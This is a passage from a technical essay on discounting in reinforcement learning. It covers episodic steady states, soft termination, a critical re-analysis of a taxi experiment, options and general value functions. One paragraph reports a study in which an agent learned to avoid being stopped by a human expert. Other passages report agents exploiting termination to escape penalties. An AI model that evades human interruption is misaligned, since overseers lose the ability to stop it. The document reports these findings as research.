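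In Huang's model, a terminal state is a normal state in which the agent spends one real time step. The agent can receive a reward there, and a win and a loss can be separate terminal states with different rewards. The discount is 0 for terminal states and 1 for all others. Any action the agent takes in a terminal state starts the next episode.

Huang calls such a model an episodic learning process if it satisfies two conditions, homogeneity and finiteness. Homogeneity means that all initial states have the same next-state probabilities, regardless of the action. The terminal states are the initial states and any others with these probabilities, so a terminal state also starts the next episode. Finiteness means that the average episode length is finite under every policy.

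The three-state chain does not satisfy homogeneity, because going left and going right from $s_1$ lead to different states. Adding $s_4$ fixes this if each episode starts there, since every action in $s_4$ leads to $s_1$. The chain still fails the finiteness condition, because an agent that always goes left never finishes. Huang gives another example of this failure, pole balancing without a time limit, where a good enough policy might keep the pole up forever. Limiting episode length is one way to guarantee finiteness.

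Huang proves that under these conditions every policy has a unique stationary distribution. If the agent can reach a state, it can do so within one episode from any terminal state. Each episode therefore has the same positive chance of visiting that state, and since episodes have a finite average length, the average time between visits is also finite. A standard theorem about Markov chains then gives the unique distribution. The proof handles one policy at a time, so it also works for the 0.75 policy in the chain with $s_4$, even though the chain as a whole fails the finiteness condition.

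In Huang's model, a steady state exists because episodes end and start again. Researchers had usually assumed that a steady state exists in continuing tasks and regarded it as irrelevant or degenerate in episodic ones.

However, the agent's state probabilities may not converge to the stationary distribution, even if it is unique. If every episode lasts exactly three steps, an agent that starts in $s_1$ will always be there at steps 3, 6 and 9, and never in between. Huang shows that the probabilities do converge if two possible episode lengths are coprime, meaning they share no factor other than 1. Adding an idle step at the start of some episodes ensures this, because $n$ and $n+1$ are always coprime.

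Huang tested this on simulated robots. The state probabilities for a one-legged hopper settled after about two average episode lengths, and those for a humanoid after about 24. For the HalfCheetah, they kept fluctuating. With a random number of idle steps between episodes, the probabilities for both the humanoid and the HalfCheetah settled after about three average episode lengths. The robot does not have to wait, because renumbering the time steps in the recorded data has the same effect.

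The steady state also connects two measures of performance. Huang proves that

$$J_{\text{epi}}(\pi)=J_{\text{avg}}(\pi)\cdot \mathbb{E}_\pi[T]$$

where $J_{\text{epi}}$ is the expected total reward in an episode, $J_{\text{avg}}$ is the average reward per step and $T$ is the episode length. In the chain with $s_4$, where the step out of $s_4$ has a reward of 0, the agent averages about −0.83 per step over episodes of 6.04 steps. The product is −5.04.

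$T$ depends on the policy, so the best policy by one measure may not be the best by the other. The three-state chain is an extreme case because every policy averages −1 per step once the exit leads back to $s_1$. The end of each episode therefore has to be marked, which White and Huang do with the zero discount.

The two measures agree when all episodes have the same length. *Optimistic Q-learning for average reward and episodic reinforcement learning* (2024) uses this to treat a task with episodes of $H$ steps as an average-reward task. It replaces the absorbing state with a transition to the start. It also makes $H$ copies of every state, one for each step, so that the policy can depend on how much time is left.

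Other recent work joins episodes in much the same way. *Deep SPI* (2025) defines an episodic process as one with a reset state that gives no reward, and treats having terminal states that lead back to the initial state as equivalent. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) turns standard episodic benchmarks into continuing tasks by sending the agent from any terminal state to the start with a reward of 0.

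Huang also derives a policy gradient theorem for episodic tasks from the steady state. It expresses the gradient as an average over the agent's non-terminal steps, multiplied by the average episode length minus 1. Many algorithms leave out this factor as if it were a constant, which changes the size of the learning steps but not the direction of the gradient. In Huang's test on the hopper, the average episode length grew sevenfold during training, and gradient estimates without the factor were clearly biased after 100 updates.

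Huang credits the link between episodes to the Horde paper and White, among others. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020), one reviewer also said that the link was not new, and that the paper's advance was its analysis of the resulting process. Another suspected that experts already knew the results implicitly, but noted that nobody had discussed them in detail.

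### Is a transition-based discount necessary?

White concludes that transition-based discounting is "necessary" to specify episodic and continuing tasks in a unified way. Huang's model seems to be a counterexample, since it covers both kinds of task with a state-based discount. Huang quotes White's conclusion and calls the choice of discount a major technical difference between the two papers.

But Huang's quotation omits the condition at the start of White's sentence, that the designer wants to keep the task separate from the environment. Huang doesn't try to separate them. In Huang's setup, the environment includes the terminal states and the rule that the next episode starts from them regardless of the action. White's equivalence theorem already implies that a state-based discount will work once such states are available. So the two papers don't contradict each other, and Huang says they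 agree on the larger idea of joining episodes into one endless process.

White's encoding needs a transition from the end of one episode to the start of the next, and a learner that receives the right discount with each transition. The start can be any state, including one the agent also visits during an episode. Huang's encoding instead needs a separate step at the end of each episode, in a state where the agent's action has no effect on what follows. Some simulators already have such a step, for example when a game shows its final screen before restarting. In that case the terminal state already exists, so a state-based discount requires no changes to the environment.

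Even with the condition, it is too strong to call a transition-based discount "necessary" for every task. A state-based discount leaves the environment unchanged in the kitchen task, but it can't do so in the three-state chain. A designer needs the discount to depend on the transition if one method must work for all tasks without first checking how the agent can enter each state.

The choice also depends on how many tasks share the environment. Huang's model suits an agent that repeats one task, because the end of an episode is a real event that sends the agent back to the start. In the office robot example, the kitchen's discount is 0 for the kitchen task, but the kitchen is not a terminal state in Huang's sense because the robot's next position still depends on what it does there.

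## Partial termination and the taxi experiment

A discount of 0, which White calls hard termination, suits the end of an episode. But a designer may also want to mark a subgoal within a longer task, such as a taxi picking up a passenger it still has to drive somewhere. For these cases, White proposes soft termination, which gives the transition a small positive discount $\varepsilon$. If we interpret the discount as the probability of continuing, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ means that the task continues after the subgoal one time in ten.

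### An exchange rate

Suppose two routes pass through a subgoal. Route A costs 2 before the subgoal and 10 after it, while route B costs 3 before and 5 after. If the transition into the subgoal has a discount of $\varepsilon$ and every other discount is 1, the discounted cost is $2 + 10\varepsilon$ for A and $3 + 5\varepsilon$ for B.

| $\varepsilon$ | Cost of A | Cost of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
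| 0 | 2 | 3 | A |
| 0.1 | 3 | 3.5 | A |
| 0.2 | 4 | 4 | tie |
| 0.5 | 7 | 5.5 | B |
| 1 | 12 | 8 | B |

B has 1 more unit of cost before the subgoal and 5 fewer after it, so it is better when $5\varepsilon$ exceeds 1. One unit of cost after the subgoal counts as much as $\varepsilon$ units before it. With several subgoals in a row the discounts multiply, so at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ a cost after two subgoals counts 1% as much as the same cost before them.

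A designer who cares about total cost should set $\varepsilon$ to 1, which means no termination. A smaller $\varepsilon$ needs another justification, such as that a shorter horizon makes the problem easier to solve. In White's motivating case, two policies do equally well up to the subgoal but very differently afterwards, so any positive $\varepsilon$ is enough to rank the better one higher. When the policies aren't tied up to the subgoal, the ranking can depend on the size of $\varepsilon$.

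*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) gives an example of what goes wrong with hard termination. A robot has to leave a room by one of two doors and then reach a goal in the next room, with a reward of −1 per step. The goal is 2 steps from the upper door and 6 from the lower one. If the subtask "leave the room" ends at either door, a robot closer to the lower door goes through it, even when the upper door would make the whole trip shorter. Dietterich calls such a policy recursively optimal because it solves each subtask optimally in isolation, although it does not solve the whole task optimally.

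Dietterich's remedy is a lump sum for finishing the subtask, −2 at the upper door and −6 at the lower one. This gives the best overall route, but the programmer has to guess the right values. Soft termination adds $\varepsilon$ times the value of the next state, which automatically provides a scaled-down version of the lump sum. But at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the difference between the doors shrinks from 4 to 0.4. That is less than the penalty for one step, so the robot would choose the upper door only if it were no farther than the lower one. It would accept a detour of one step only if $\varepsilon$ were above 0.25. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) keeps the lump sum but bases it on the agent's estimate of the value of the state where the subtask stops.

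### The taxi

White demonstrates soft termination on a version of Dietterich's taxi problem. The taxi drives on a 5 by 5 grid with platforms at (0,0), (0,4), (3,0) and (4,4). It must collect a passenger from one platform and deliver them to another. Each step gives a reward of −1, except a successful pickup or drop-off, which gives 0.

White adds the taxi's orientation to the state and penalizes turning. A right turn adds an extra penalty of 0.05, a left turn 0.1 and a reversal 0.2, and these penalties double when the taxi carries a passenger. The 25 squares, five possible places for the passenger (including the taxi), four destinations and four orientations give 2,000 states. White computes the policies iteratively.

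In the example trip, the taxi starts at (2,3) facing east, the passenger waits at (4,4), and the destination is (3,0). The discount is 0.99 except at the subgoal.

| Discount at the subgoal | Route to the passenger | Route after pickup | Reported total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on the pickup transition | (3,3), (3,4), (4,4) | (4,3), (4,2), (4,1), (4,0), (3,0) | −7.7 |
| 0 on the pickup transition | (3,3), (4,3), (4,4) | (3,4), (3,3), (3,2), (3,1), (3,0) | −8 |
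| 0 on entering the state "at source, passenger in taxi" | (3,3), (4,3), (4,4) | (4,3), (4,4), (4,3), … | no delivery |

With hard termination, the taxi turns as little as possible on the way to the passenger. It arrives facing north and then has to make two left turns, each with the doubled penalty. With soft termination, it makes one more turn before the pickup, arrives facing east and needs only right turns afterwards.

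White also ran each policy 5,000 times for 100 steps, along with policies for a range of constant discounts. White reports the average number of completed deliveries and the average extra cost of turning:

| Discount | Deliveries | Turning cost |
|---|---|---|
| Soft termination (0.1) | 7.74 | 5.54 |
| Hard termination (0) | 7.73 | 5.83 |
| State-based (0) | 0.00 | 18.8 |
| Constant 0.1 | 0.00 | 2.48 |
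| Constant 0.3 | 0.02 | 2.49 |
| Constant 0.5 | 0.04 | 2.51 |
| Constant 0.6 | 0.03 | 2.49 |
| Constant 0.7 | 7.12 | 4.52 |
| Constant 0.8 | 7.34 | 4.62 |
| Constant 0.9 | 3.52 | 4.57 |
| Constant 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.45 |

Soft and hard termination lead to the same number of deliveries, within the reported error of 0.03. Soft termination reduces the total penalty from turning by about 5%. But most of the 100 steps also carry a penalty of 1 each, so the overall penalty falls by only about 0.3%. The state-based result shows a much larger difference.

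### Why the taxi hovers

The state-based discount is 0 whenever the taxi is at the source with the passenger on board. This was meant to mark the completed pickup, but the condition becomes true again each time the taxi drives away and comes back. Each return removes all later penalties from the taxi's calculation.

If we ignore turns and the 0.99 discount, leaving the platform and coming back gives a return of −2. Driving to the destination gives −5, and the drive to the next passenger lowers the return further. The loop is therefore the optimal policy for the task as specified. The taxi repeats it forever and receives a reward of about −1 per step, but its value function never includes more than one lap.

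Soft termination would not fix this. With a state-based discount of $\varepsilon$, the endless loop has a value of $-2/(1-\varepsilon)$, which is only −2.22 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Even if we count only the five moves to the destination, $\varepsilon$ would have to exceed 0.6 for delivery to be better. The transition-based version avoids the loop because its low discount applies only to a successful pickup, and the taxi can't make another one until it has delivered the passenger. A state-based discount would also work with an extra state after the pickup, like $s_4$ in the chain.

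Dietterich had found the same kind of mistake in the two-room problem and called it an "undesired termination" bug. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the subtask for the second room ends when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. A door is nearer than the goal from most squares, so the robot walks back out, then goes in again under the first subtask.

Agents also get stuck at subgoals for a different reason. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses an agent in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* that stays on the top rung of a ladder and never completes the level, because a learned reward function keeps giving it reward for being there. The taxi, by contrast, hovers without ever receiving a positive reward.

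### When ending is attractive

The taxi's loop pays because all the rewards it avoids are negative. In general, suppose a transition has an ordinary discount of $\gamma$ and leads to a state with value $v$. If the designer lowers the discount to $\varepsilon$, the return changes by

$$(\varepsilon - \gamma)\,v$$

The first factor is negative, so the agent gains if $v$ is negative and loses if $v$ is positive. An agent that receives −1 on every step at a discount of 0.99 has a value of −100. It gains 99 from a hard termination and 89 from a soft one with a discount of 0.1. If the reward is +1 per step, the agent loses the same amounts. Soft termination therefore weakens the incentive by about a tenth but doesn't change its direction.

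This also explains why White's taxi has an incentive to pick up passengers under hard termination. A pickup gives a reward of 0 and no later rewards count, while driving around gives a reward of -1 per step. If the designer added 2 to every reward, the taxi would avoid passengers, because a pickup would give a total of 2, while driving around indefinitely would give about 1 per step, for a total near 100.

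Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found both problems in imitation learning, where an agent copies an expert and a classifier rewards it for behaving like the expert. One common reward formula is never negative, which encourages agents to move in loops near the expert's path without finishing. Another is never positive, which encourages them to finish early.

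Their example has three states. The expert moves from the first to the second for a reward of about 0.3, then to the goal for about 0.477. Going back from the second state to the first earns roughly 0. At a discount of 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.77, but an agent that goes back once before reaching the goal gets 1.06. Kostrikov and colleagues solve this by also learning a reward for the absorbing state, so that ending the episode can be good or bad depending on what the expert did. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two effects survival bias and termination bias.

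Some designers use the effect on purpose. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) restricts the rewards in an aircraft-style landing task to negative values, because ending an episode in that task generally means success. In other cases the effect is unwanted. In an experiment in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an episode ended whenever an expert stopped the agent, with no penalty for the stop itself. Because the agent lost all later rewards when an episode ended early, it still learned to avoid being stopped, and its success rate collapsed.

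The same reasoning applies to language models that fix software bugs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Arctic-SWE* that, under a length penalty, an agent that gives up after two turns is penalized very little, so it can score higher than one that tries for a hundred turns and fails. They give malformed or truncated output a reward of −1 to remove the incentive to give up early. However, their main training run had no length penalty, so it did not test how well this works.

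### How much the experiment supports

White's numbers don't follow from the rewards in the paper. If the second coordinate increases towards the north, which fits White's remark that hard termination leads to more left turns, the turning costs are:

| Route | Before pickup | After pickup | Weighted cost at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported for soft termination | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
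| Reported for hard termination | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.14 |

The first route incurs 0.05 more penalty before the pickup and 0.20 less after it, so the taxi should prefer it only if $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.25. At White's value of 0.1, the taxi should take the same route as under hard termination. The next trip doesn't change this, because the taxi's final orientation affects only the penalty for its next move, by at most 0.15, and the pickup discount reduces that to 0.015.

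The reported totals don't match either. Each route has eight moves at −1, so with turning penalties the totals should be −8.35 and −8.5. The hovering taxi reverses on almost every step with a passenger on board, so it should lose close to 40 over 100 steps, about twice the reported 18.8. White's program probably used somewhat different rewards from those in the text. The principle still holds, because an $\varepsilon$ of 0.3 would select the better route under the stated rewards. But White tried only one value of $\varepsilon$ in one small environment, and this calculation shows how much the result can depend on that choice.

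White also scores the policies by undiscounted total reward, which is not the objective in any of the three tasks. The hard-termination policy is optimal for its own task but suboptimal by this measure. If the designer wants to maximize total reward, the obvious specification is to leave the pickup discount at 0.99. The case for soft termination then depends on whether that specification fails.

The constant discount does fail in White's table, with 0.01 deliveries per run. White says that it should in theory find the same route as soft termination. He attributes the failure to numerical imprecision, because small differences in orientation are hard to distinguish in a long discounted sum. Imprecision could explain a poor choice of turns, but it hardly explains a taxi that delivers almost nobody. At a discount of 0.99, never delivering is worth about −100, while delivering at the rate in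 the table is worth about −90. Rounding errors in an ordinary computer are many orders of magnitude smaller than this difference.

For low constant discounts, the stated rewards suggest a simpler explanation. A pickup avoids one unit of penalty, but a right turn towards the passenger adds an immediate penalty of 0.05. At a discount of 0.5, a pickup five moves away is worth only $0.5^5 \approx 0.03$, which is less than the penalty for the turn. A taxi that can drive straight on, or push against a wall without turning, therefore gets a higher return by ignoring the passenger. At a discount of 0.7, the same pickup is worth 0.17, and deliveries in the table also begin at 0.7.

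A constant discount of 0.8 does about as well as soft termination on total reward. The total is about −89.9 for the constant discount and −90.1 for soft termination, counting two steps per delivery as penalty-free and including the penalties for turning. The taxi makes fewer deliveries at 0.8 but incurs a smaller total penalty for turning.

The experiment therefore shows clearly that a badly placed state-based termination can ruin a task, but it gives little support to the claim that soft termination improves on the alternatives. Because White calculated the policies from a known model, the experiment also can't show whether soft subgoals would help an agent that learns from experience.

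### Later uses of partial termination

No later experiment seems to have tested soft termination at a subgoal in the way White proposed. *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models* (2022), from White's group, uses a discount of 0 on reaching a subgoal and accounts for what comes next by planning over the subgoals. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) uses a varying discount during learning and reports better performance with it. However, that discount is an estimate of how likely an outside party, such as a human supervisor, is to let the agent continue, not a value the designer chooses.

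The closest test comes from robotics, where partial termination serves as a penalty. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot to walk without breaking limits such as those on joint torque, speed and contact force. Larger violations give a higher termination probability $\delta$, and the discount becomes $\gamma(1-\delta)$. *CaT* doesn't cite White, but its discount depends on the state and action, and a termination doesn't reset the robot. Unlike White's discount, $\delta$ also reduces the reward on the current step.

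For most limits, the maximum $\delta$ rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. At 0.25, the worst violation lowers an ordinary discount of 0.99 to about 0.74. Knee or body collisions and excessive foot forces can lower it to 0.

In simulation on flat ground, agents trained this way earned an average total reward of 682.9 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. When every violation caused a hard termination, the agents earned 0. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that an untrained robot always breaks some limit, so hard termination leaves it with no feedback to learn from. An established method for learning under constraints earned 593.2 and exceeded the torque limit 8% of the time. A real robot running the policies crossed four kinds of obstacle in 79% of attempts.

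This is good evidence that partial termination can make learning possible where hard termination prevents it. Its purpose here is the reverse of White's, though, because the taxi should reach its subgoal while the robot should avoid its violations. The method therefore needs rewards that are never negative, or the robot could escape future negative rewards by falling. *SoloParkour* (2024), which applies the method to a robot with camera input, adds a bonus of 0.5 per step and raises any negative total to 0.

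The size of the partial discount still has to be tuned. In *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026) used the method to train a simulated spacecraft to approach, grip and steady a tumbling object. The original formula divides each violation by roughly the largest one in recent training data. If the approach produces violations of 10 units, a violation of 0.1 during the grip gets only 1% of the maximum termination probability, so the agent has almost no reason to avoid it. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues split each limit with this problem into a loose one that always applies and a tight one that applies only during contact, each with its own scale. The resulting policy succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 simulated trials.

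## Options and predictions as special cases

Picking up a passenger is a subtask that ends while the taxi keeps driving. Researchers often describe such subtasks as options. An option has a policy $\pi$, a stopping probability $\beta(s)$, and an initiation set $\mathcal{I}$ of states where the agent may start it. In the 1999 options paper, Sutton and colleagues give the example of a robot docking with its battery charger. The robot may start this option wherever the charger is in sight, and the option ends when the robot has docked or can no longer see the charger.

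White turns an option into an RL task by setting

$$\gamma(s,a,s') = 1-\beta(s'), \qquad i(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s\in\mathcal{I}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The policy set contains only $\pi$, or all candidate policies if the agent still has to learn how to dock. The task uses the environment's rewards. In the docking example, the discount is 0 on any transition where the robot reaches the charger or loses sight of it, and 1 on all others. The discount depends only on the state the robot enters, so options in this form need only a state-based discount.

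### What the translation changes

The agent can choose an option only from states in its initiation set $\mathcal{I}$, and the designer doesn't have to define a policy outside that set. Interest only sets how much accuracy counts in each state, so a robot with zero interest in the next room could still start docking there, using a policy that nobody has trained for that room. White argues that the agent should run the policy only from states of interest, since it will have learned the policy poorly elsewhere, but the RL task doesn't enforce this. A program that chooses among options must either store $\mathcal{I}$ separately or treat zero interest as a ban.

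In return, the designer can use degrees of interest, such as 5 near the charger and 1 in the rest of the room. If the option can continue into a state with zero interest, that state's value may be inaccurate, and the Bellman equation carries the error back to the states that matter. Sutton and colleagues consider it natural for $\mathcal{I}$ to include every state where the option might continue, which removes this risk.

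Options can also depend on everything that has happened since they began, such as an option that stops after 20 steps. The translation doesn't cover these unless the state includes a step counter.

A further change is necessary if the main task has a constant discount $\gamma_c$ below 1. To compare an option's rewards with other rewards, the agent must discount them at the same rate, so the discount becomes

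$$\gamma(s,a,s') = \gamma_c\,\big(1-\beta(s')\big)$$

For an option that takes five steps at a reward of −1 each, the first formula gives a value of −5. With $\gamma_c=0.9$, the second gives about −4.10.

The product is correct for calculating values, but the agent can't use it to decide when to stop. On the way to the charger, $\beta$ is 0 and the product is 0.9. An agent that treated 0.9 as its probability of continuing would abandon the option on one step in ten. The agent therefore needs $\beta$ as well as the product.

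Even $\beta$ need not determine when the agent reconsiders its choice. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, separate the end of a subtask's rewards from the moment when the agent may switch to another subtask. They compare four cases in a small grid world with a reward of −1 per step and no discounting:

| Agent trained to | Agent must finish each subtask | Agent may switch on every step |
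|---|---|---|
| finish each subtask | −12 | −11 |
| switch on every step | −14 | −8 |

The subtasks have the same rewards and endings in all four cases. The RL task for a subtask therefore does not specify how long the agent should pursue it.

### Predicting where an option stops

Planning with an option requires predicting how much reward the agent will collect on the way and where it will stop. Sutton and colleagues show the benefit of planning with options on a grid of four rooms, with two options per room, one leading to each exit. When the goal was in a hallway between rooms, planning with these options gave accurate values for every square after two rounds of calculation, whereas planning with single moves spread accurate values by only one square per round.

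Sutton and Barto define the two parts of an option's model as

$$r(s,\omega)=\mathbb{E}\big[R_1+\gamma_c R_2+\cdots+\gamma_c^{\tau-1}R_\tau\big], \qquad p(g\mid s,\omega)=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma_c^k\,\Pr(S_k=g,\ \tau=k)$$

where $\omega$ is the option, $s$ is the state where it starts, $\tau$ is the step at which it stops, and $g$ is a possible stopping state. These formulas keep discounting and termination separate. The constant $\gamma_c$ sets the weights, and $\beta$ affects only the distribution of $\tau$.

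A transition-based discount gives the same numbers. The reward part is the value function of the RL task with discount $\gamma_c(1-\beta(s'))$. The stopping part uses the same discount but replaces the reward with

$$c(s,a,s')=\gamma_c\,\beta(s')\,\mathbf{1}[s'=g]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[s'=g]$ is 1 if the agent enters $g$ and 0 otherwise. To see why, consider a path that enters $g$ at step $k$. Its contribution to the return is the product of the $k-1$ earlier discounts and the new signal:

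$$\prod_{j=1}^{k-1}\gamma_c\big(1-\beta(S_j)\big)\times\gamma_c\,\beta(g)=\gamma_c^k\times\prod_{j=1}^{k-1}\big(1-\beta(S_j)\big)\times\beta(g)$$

The factors after $\gamma_c^k$ give the probability that the option continues at each of the first $k-1$ arrivals and then stops at $g$. Averaging over paths and summing over $k$ gives $p(g\mid s,\omega)$.

In the three-state chain, take an option that always goes right, stops in $s_2$ with probability 1/2, and always stops in $s_3$. Let $\gamma_c$ be 0.9 and start in $s_1$. The option stops in $s_2$ after one step or in $s_3$ after two, with equal probability. The model is therefore

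$$r=-1-0.45=-1.45,\qquad p(s_2)=0.9\times0.5=0.45,\qquad p(s_3)=0.81\times0.5=0.405$$

The last two numbers add up to 0.855 instead of 1 because they include the discount for the time taken. If the agent continues to the right after the option stops, and the exit ends the episode, $s_2$ is worth −1.9 and $s_3$ is worth −1. The value of $s_1$ is then $-1.45+0.45\times(-1.9)+0.405\times(-1)=-2.71$, the same as when the agent goes right one step at a time.

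Sutton and Barto also express the stopping part as a prediction, but their signal is $\beta(s')\,\mathbf{1}[s'=g]$, without the factor $\gamma_c$. With their own definition of the return, this gives 0.5 and 0.45 in the example, both too high by a factor of $1/\gamma_c$. The value of $s_1$ would then be −2.85.

The designer can also replace the indicator with a value $U(s')$ for stopping in $s'$. Adding $\gamma_c\beta(s')U(s')$ to the ordinary reward gives the update that Liu and Jing use for their options. The earlier rule for lump sums would instead weight $U(s')$ by 1 minus the discount, which treats ordinary discounting as if it were stopping. With $\gamma_c=0.9$ and $\beta=0.5$, that weight would be 0.55 instead of 0.45.

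### General value functions

Both parts of an option's model are general value functions (GVFs). A GVF is the expected discounted sum of any signal, called the cumulant, under a chosen policy and discount function. The cumulant doesn't have to be a reward; Sutton and Barto mention sounds, colours and even other predictions. In the Horde paper, Sutton and colleagues give the example of a game whose reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. With a cumulant of 1 per move, a learner can predict how much longer the game will last.

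*Continual Auxiliary Task Learning* (2022) specifies a general value function (GVF) by a policy, a discount and a cumulant that depends on the whole transition. This GVF can be written as an RL task whose policy set contains only that policy, whose reward function is the cumulant, and whose discount is the same. The task's interest function has no counterpart in the GVF's definition. If the policy set contains many policies, the same tuple describes a control problem. Horde also has control learners, which choose the action with the highest estimated value.

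One GVF can use another's output. In an example from the Horde paper, a robot's first learner predicts the chance of a high bump-sensor reading within a few seconds of random movement, which defines being "near an obstacle". A second learner predicts whether the robot will be near an obstacle after following a wall to its end. The first learner's estimate is part of the second learner's cumulant, so the second learner's target keeps changing until the first estimate stabilizes.

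### Predicting a collision

White shows what transition-based discounts add to GVFs by having the taxi predict the probability of hitting a wall under a given policy. A collision leaves the taxi in the same state, so White sets $\gamma(s,a,s)=0$ whenever $a$ is a movement action. White doesn't give the cumulant, but the natural choice is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

No discount on the original states alone can mark this event. Consider a square next to a wall. The taxi can enter its state by driving there from a neighbouring square, which should not end the prediction. It can also "enter" the same state by hitting the wall and staying put, which should end it. A state-based discount would have to be both 1 and 0 for that state. (As with the chain, an extra state for "just hit a wall" would solve this.)

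The discount must also depend on the action, because trying to pick up a passenger who isn't there leaves the taxi's state unchanged, just as hitting a wall does. The same discount can define an option that no $\beta(s')$ on the original states can express, such as "drive east until you hit a wall".

The zero discount on collisions isn't enough to make the prediction useful. Suppose a careless taxi hits a wall on 10% of its steps and a careful one on 0.1%. Both pick up a passenger on another 5% of steps, and these chances are the same in every state.

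| Discount on a collision | Discount on a pickup | Discount on other steps | Careless taxi | Careful taxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.02 |

If collisions don't end the prediction, the result is a discounted count of collisions, which can be far above 1. If only collisions end it and there is no discounting, the result is the probability of ever hitting a wall, which is 1 for both taxis because even the careful one hits a wall eventually.

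To get a useful probability, the designer needs something else that can end the prediction. With a zero discount on pickups, the result is the probability of a collision before the next pickup. With a constant discount of 0.99, it is the probability of a collision before a random clock stops, where the clock has a 1% chance of stopping after each step. This second probability is not the chance of a collision within, say, 100 steps, which is almost 1 for the careless taxi and about 0.095 for the careful one.

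Sutton and Barto describe a vacuum-cleaning robot that learns to predict whether its battery might run out before it gets back to the charger. The robot turns back whenever the prediction is above zero. Besides the battery running out, the prediction has a natural second ending when the robot reaches the charger, which gives a result of 0. The correct answer depends on the size of the house, the room and the age of the battery, so it would be hard to program by hand.

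### Many predictions from one stream

A robot can follow only one policy at a time, but its designer may want predictions about hundreds of policies. According to the Horde paper, the robot's behaviour matches a typical target policy only occasionally, and rarely for more than a few steps. If each step independently had a one-half chance of matching, the chance of ten consecutive matches would be 1 in 1,024, so a learner that could use only complete ten-step runs would have very little data.

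Temporal-difference learning can use the fragments of experience because it updates from single transitions. Horde's learners estimate action values, and each averages over the next actions according to its own target policy, so it can learn from a single observed step even if its policy would take a different action on the next one. For longer stretches, the algorithm weights the data by the ratio of each action's probability under the target policy to its probability under the behaviour policy.

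Suppose an empty taxi tries to drive east and hits a wall in state $s$. Three learners could use this transition as follows, where $v(s)$ is each learner's own estimate under its own policy:

| Prediction | Cumulant | Discount | New target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision before the next pickup | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Steps until the next pickup | 1 | 1 | $1+v(s)$ |
| Return in the driving task | −1 | 0.99 | $-1+0.99\,v(s)$ |

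The collision ends only the first prediction, just as entering the kitchen ended only one of the two office tasks. All three learners can use the same features, so the program needs to calculate them only once. In Horde, each learner's computation per step grows in proportion to the number of features and doesn't increase as the robot gathers more experience.

Horde shared data using state-based discounts, so sharing data does not require transition-based discounts. Transition-based discounts help with events like a collision, which would otherwise need an extra state.

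### Predicting machine failures

*General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (Yan, Sarabi and colleagues, 2026) uses one GVF to predict how long a machine will last and one for each way it could fail. There are no actions to choose, so the policy is the way the machine normally runs. The first GVF has a cumulant of 1 for every step until failure. Each of the others has a cumulant of 1 if the machine fails in that way and 0 otherwise. All the discounts are 0 when the machine enters a failure state.

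Without further discounting, the first GVF is the expected remaining life, and the others are the probabilities of each kind of failure. These probabilities are informative because, as in the taxi example, each prediction can also end through a kind of failure other than the one being predicted.

A discount below 1 changes the result. Suppose a machine is equally likely to fail from a crack after 20 steps or from wear after 200. At a discount of 0.995, the two GVFs are about 0.455 and 0.184. Rescaled to add up to 1, they become 71% for the crack and 29% for wear. Yan and colleagues prove that discounting always shifts the scores towards kinds of failure that tend to come sooner. In their own simulation, they therefore use no discount to predict the kind of failure, but a discount of 0.995 to predict remaining life.

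They then use a formula to convert the discounted life back into a number of steps, but the formula is exact only if the time of failure is certain. For the machine in the example, it gives about 90 steps, although the average remaining life is 110.

In the simulation, they trained a neural network on 420 machines and tested it on 600 others. With TD learning, its average error was 6.2% of a machine's lifetime, compared with 7.2% for the same network trained directly on the known outcomes. The TD-trained network also identified the kind of failure better, scoring 0.85 against 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1.

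The difference between TD learning and direct training was much larger on incomplete records from C-MAPSS, NASA's simulated jet-engine data. Yan and colleagues cut the records into short fragments that did not identify the engine and usually did not include its failure. With 10% of the fragments, TD learning had errors of 23% to 26% of an engine's lifetime on the four data sets, compared with 41% to 65% for direct training. With complete records, the errors were 20% to 22% for TD learning and 22% to 29% for direct training.

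Direct training could use only the fragments that contained a failure, so this test mainly shows the advantage of learning from single transitions. It doesn't compare separate discounts with a shared one. Yan and colleagues also chose their settings partly by the error on the test engines, which may make the C-MAPSS results look too good.

The experiment also shows that predictions learned from the same data may need separate networks. On the complete engine records, a trace parameter $\lambda$ of 1 worked best for predicting remaining life but made predictions of failure type worse, so Yan and colleagues had to train a separate network with $\lambda=0$ for failure type.

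## Bellman equations and when they have a unique solution

With a constant discount below 1, the Bellman equation always has exactly one solution. A transition-based discount can be 1 on almost every transition, so that guarantee no longer applies. In the three-state chain, only the exit has a discount below 1, yet the values were finite and unique. We can see why by combining the probabilities and discounts into one matrix.

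### The discounted transition matrix

White defines the discounted transition matrix as

$$P_{\pi,\gamma}(s,s')=\sum_a \pi(s,a)\Pr(s,a,s')\,\gamma(s,a,s')$$

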